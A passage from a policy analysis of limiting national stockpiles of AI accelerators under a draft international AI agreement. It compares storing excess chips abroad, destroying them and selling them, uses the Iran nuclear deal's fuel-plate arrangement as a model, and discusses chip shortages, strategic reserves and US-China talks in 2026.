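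| Destroyed | 3 months with factories running, 14 months with factories idle | How fast production restarts |
| Stored abroad | Weeks, or never | Whether the host releases them |

Installing the excess avoids waste but leaves the chips ready to run. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to address this by requiring a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state would have to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. A state that complied would have almost nothing left to break out with, so a cap matters mainly if a state ignores the withdrawal rules. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

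Inspectors could delay the misuse of installed chips by requiring slow network cables between them. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a withdrawing state would have to refit the data centre before a large training run. The delay would be short if the state had fast networking equipment in storage. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but current chips aren't secure enough for such remote controls. They cite an estimate that controls able to resist secret tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, and think that fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years.

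Selling the excess moves it without reducing the world's total stock. The draft presumes approval for sales between members and refusal for sales to anyone else, so the buyer would need room under its own cap. If several large holders had to sell at once, they might find few buyers.

Destruction is the only method that doesn't rely on another government, and it's expensive. At the $27,000 per chip that IFP reports for Chinese orders, 300,000 H200s are worth $8.1 billion. The US constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so American taxpayers would probably pay for chips destroyed in the US. Owners would prefer to destroy old logic dies and keep their HBM, which is scarce and fits newer accelerators. But a withdrawing state would probably wait longest to replace HBM, so the agreement would have to specify which parts must be destroyed.

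### Iran's research-reactor fuel

Storage abroad has a close precedent in the Iran nuclear deal, whose Joint Commission approved such an arrangement in December 2015. Iran held partly finished fuel plates, containing uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent, for its research reactor in Tehran. It agreed to send the plates abroad before the deal took effect, in exchange for natural uranium. As the plates came back, Iran would repay a proportionate share of the natural uranium's value.

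These plates would return in the small lots mentioned earlier, each of no more than 5 kilograms of uranium oxide. Iran could request the first lot immediately, but each later one had to wait until inspectors had verified that Iran had used the one before. Iran also had to irradiate the fuel until it gave off at least 1 rem an hour at a distance of one metre, which made it harder to handle. Any new loose scrap had to be sent out of the country.

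Five kilograms of the oxide contains about 4.2 kilograms of uranium, including roughly 0.85 kilograms of uranium-235, which is 3.4 per cent of the IAEA's 25-kilogram "significant quantity". If Iran had taken a delivery and then broken the deal, the unused oxide would have brought it only slightly closer to a weapon.

### Dies in one country, memory in another

An agreement on chips could improve on this arrangement, because different countries can hold the parts an accelerator needs. Suppose a state has one million accelerators installed and parts for 200,000 H100s above its cap. It sends the 200,000 logic dies to one country and the one million HBM stacks to another. When the state needs replacements, the hosts release a lot with five stacks for every die. They release the next lot only after inspectors confirm that the new accelerators are running in a monitored data centre and that the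 state has handed over an equal number of broken ones and every part that failed in packaging.

The last condition corresponds to the rule on Iran's scrap. If only 75 per cent of accelerators survived packaging, as with Huawei's 910C, a batch of 5,000 dies would produce 1,250 failures, many of which would still contain usable memory.

The size of a lot depends on how often accelerators fail. If packaging and testing take two months and installation and inspection take another month, the state can receive four lots a year. The table ignores packaging losses.

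| Accelerators that fail each year | Replacements needed | Accelerators per lot | Time for one lot to complete a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 per cent | 4,500 | 1,125 | 36 years |
| 2 per cent | 20,000 | 5,000 | 8 years |
| 5 per cent | 50,000 | 12,500 | 3 years |

A batch in proportion to Iran's would be about 2,700 H100s, or 3.4 per cent of the 80,000 that could complete such a run in six months. That would be enough at the lowest failure rate but not at the others. Even small batches matter if the dangerous amount of training is much lower. 5,000 H100s alone would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six days.

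Splitting the parts between two hosts prevents either from building accelerators with what it holds, and the owner can't recover a working stock unless both cooperate. The arrangement is weaker if the owner makes one of the parts itself. China makes its own logic dies, so the country holding its HBM would provide most of the protection.

Taiwan and South Korea make most of these parts, but China would be unlikely to trust either to hold its reserve. Each also has much of the industry it would need to use the parts itself. A better host would have no advanced packaging plants, few accelerators, and reasonable relations with the United States and China. It would also need an exemption for the sealed stock, because a rule that counts chips by location could otherwise put the host over its own cap.

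The owner would take on a new risk, since either host could cut off its replacements by refusing to release the next lot. The parties could reduce this risk by requiring release within a fixed time after inspectors certified the previous lot, though a host could still refuse.

Finished accelerators are harder to split, because removing the memory can ruin it. The state could keep the accelerators in one country and the server boards they need in another, but boards are probably easier to replace than HBM. For working data centres, Scher and colleagues suggest the related precaution of building important ones in third countries that could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew from the agreement.

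### How long do stored chips stay useful?

A stock is unlikely to become harmless by wearing out, because ordinary chips can last for many years in good storage. The main dangers are moisture, corrosion of exposed metal and static electricity, so manufacturers usually keep bare dies in dry nitrogen and seal packaged chips in moisture-proof bags. There is less experience with storing HBM stacks and large accelerators, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei was still putting HBM bought in 2024 into new 910Cs in 2026, which would mean HBM can last at least that long.

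Old chips also remain a risk after their sales fall. New H200s were selling poorly by late 2025, but IFP quotes Nvidia executives saying that much of the company's six-year-old Ampere generation was sold out in the cloud. Google said that even its eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

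That November, Donald Trump suggested that the United States could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The H200's price suggests that Blackwells would still be very useful then.

A stored chip could become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, 100,000 H100s taken out of storage after two years could do what would have required 900,000 at the start. The draft would ban most research into better algorithms, so the computing needed should fall more slowly if the ban works. But an owner could still lose money on a stored chip every year while its rivals had growing reason to worry about it.

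### Shortages, earthquakes and war

Companies store parts because few suppliers make them. According to IFP, TSMC has almost 90 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, and SK Hynix and Micron together have close to 80 per cent of the HBM market. SK Hynix depends on one company, Hanmi, for nearly all the machines that bond its memory dies together. A large earthquake in Taiwan could interrupt production for weeks, and a war there could stop it for years.

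The shortages of 2026 gave buyers another reason to hold stock. Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory, and some buyers reportedly offered TSMC double the usual price for wafers. SK Hynix and Micron are building more HBM factories, but IFP doesn't expect mass production there before 2027. Nvidia reportedly cancelled its new gaming processors for 2026, making it the first year in nearly three decades without a new one.

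During a shortage, a cap would discourage companies from keeping scarce parts idle, but it could also make the shortage worse. Suppose a company's logic dies arrive on time and its HBM is six months late. The dies pile up until they reach the cap, and the company has to cancel its next wafer orders. TSMC plans production well in advance and may have given the company's place to another customer by the time the HBM arrives. The company would then have HBM and no dies. Letting companies exceed the cap on one part for a few months would help, but a state could use the same allowance to build a reserve.

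A stock of 300,000 accelerators would cover three months of deliveries at 100,000 a month. If a state with one million installed accelerators used the stock only to replace failures, at 2 to 5 per cent a year, the stock would last 6 to 15 years. Under a cap, a prolonged interruption in deliveries would therefore stop a state's computing capacity from growing long before it stopped existing services.

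### Should states keep a strategic reserve?

A chip reserve is much less urgent than the oil reserves governments keep, because an economy burns oil every day, while accelerators keep working when deliveries stop. A country that depends on AI for its hospitals, power grid or armed forces still has good reason to want spares, especially if it has no chip factories. A modest cap can allow for such spares.

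A reserve large enough to keep an AI industry growing would far exceed the illustrative cap of 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the United States received 72 per cent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, in line with its share of AI computing power since 2022, three months of deliveries would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, nearly 14 times the cap. That many chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under four days. An agreement that sharply limited growth would remove most of the need for such a reserve.

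States could keep less by pooling their reserves. If ten states each want 50,000 spares, they need 500,000 in total if each keeps its own. If no more than two are likely to need their full amount at once, a shared stock of 100,000 is enough. Pooling would work for a fire or a local export dispute, but it would work badly in a war over Taiwan, when all ten might want chips in the same month.

Countries could also share computing capacity instead of chips. The staged plan that accompanies the draft by Scher and colleagues includes pooled resources, so that countries can benefit from AI without building fully independent programmes. A state whose deliveries stopped could use monitored accelerators in another country. But it would depend on that country to keep the service running, and many governments want their own chips to avoid that dependence.

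A temporary waiver to exceed the cap is of little use once supply has stopped, because a state has to fill its reserve before then. If it asks earlier, as tension rises over Taiwan, the other parties may suspect that it is preparing to withdraw. Waivers are better suited to an unexpected surplus, such as the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

The draft has a procedure that could keep such waivers short. The director-general of its technical body can change certain thresholds immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A waiver on the same terms would expire unless both the United States and China agreed to extend it.

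### Who would lose most?

The United States would lose little computing capacity from a cap on storage, because it already has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. The cap would mainly hurt chip companies and their customers, who would have less protection against late deliveries.

China would find its HBM stock harder to give up. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) describes how China makes little HBM itself and US rules block legal supply from abroad. China would therefore have no dependable way to replace what it surrendered. Beijing would probably want guaranteed supplies in return, much as Iran received natural uranium for its fuel plates.

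Guaranteed American chips might not satisfy China. According to CNA, Beijing has held back approval for large imports of H200s because it is reluctant to rely more on US technology. Beijing might instead insist on expanding its own HBM factories, and the cap would save less time as they grew.

Chinese companies also have substitutes that a narrow cap would miss. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that US rules allow. The draft defines AI chips broadly enough to include hardware made for other purposes if owners can use it effectively for AI. A cap would need a similarly broad definition, so it would apply to more ordinary businesses.

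States without chip factories have the least protection when suppliers change their rules. On 16 November 2026, the United States announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempting US-based companies. The rule took effect three days later, according to Head Topics. A local company with no chips in storage would have had almost no time to prepare.

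Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advises such states to be careful about relying on AI infrastructure they don't control, since American and Chinese companies own most of it. Those states would see a strict cap as another way to keep them dependent. The earlier formula supports a generous limit for them, because a state that makes no accelerators can reach a million only if it has them all in storage. But if the aim is to delay a single training run, stored chips are just as dangerous in a state that has no factory, so its limit has to be as low as everyone else's.

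Suppliers of raw materials can cut off even a country that has its own factories. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A chipmaker worried about losing materials will want more finished parts in storage, so trade disputes make a low cap harder to accept.

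### Would limits on output or use achieve more?

Reducing output can gain more time than reducing stocks, depending on what the agreement is meant to delay. The next table compares removing the whole stock with halving production capacity, for a state that has 200,000 accelerators in storage and can make 100,000 a month.

| | Months to one million, lines running | Months to one million, lines idle | Months to finish a Grok 4-sized run, lines running | Months to finish the run, lines idle |
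|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 19 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Stock removed | 10 | 21 | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| Capacity halved | 16 | 27 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Halving capacity adds eight months to the time it takes to reach a million accelerators, and removing the stock adds two. Removing the stock delays the training run far more than halving capacity does. If the factories are idle, removing the stock adds almost a year to the run, while halving capacity adds nothing because the stored accelerators finish the run before production restarts.

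A limit on capacity would also cost more, since the parties would have to dismantle equipment. An annual production limit, like the one the draft permits, is cheaper, but factories could speed up production after a party withdraws.

Monitoring how chips are used is the main alternative to restricting how many exist. Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring because they don't think a longer breakout time is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips". By that reasoning, the best place for stock above the cap is a monitored data centre, where it can do useful work.

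That holds only while the monitoring works. If inspectors couldn't tell whether a data centre was training a prohibited model, the draft would require its owner to switch the chips off. This would leave an idle stock with power and cooling already connected, so an agreement that relied on monitoring would need a plan for moving the chips out if the monitoring failed.

Chatham House doubts that hardware controls are enough on their own, because developers can work around a chip shortage with better algorithms. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite US export controls. Chatham House recommends combining limits on training with controls on who can use powerful models and who can rent computing, since evading all of these is harder than evading one. It is discussing export policy, but the reasoning also applies to a stock cap. A cap can limit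 how much hardware a withdrawing state starts with, but the state would still have its model files and methods.

### Have the United States and China discussed chip stocks?

No public account of the talks between the US and China mentions a limit on stored chips. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

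Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. It also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which suggests his administration would be unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in American warehouses.

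Chips have come up mainly as a trade dispute. China's account of the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen didn't mention chips, according to Head Topics, although the United States had tightened its export rules three days earlier. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December and that their trade truce would run until 10 January 2027.
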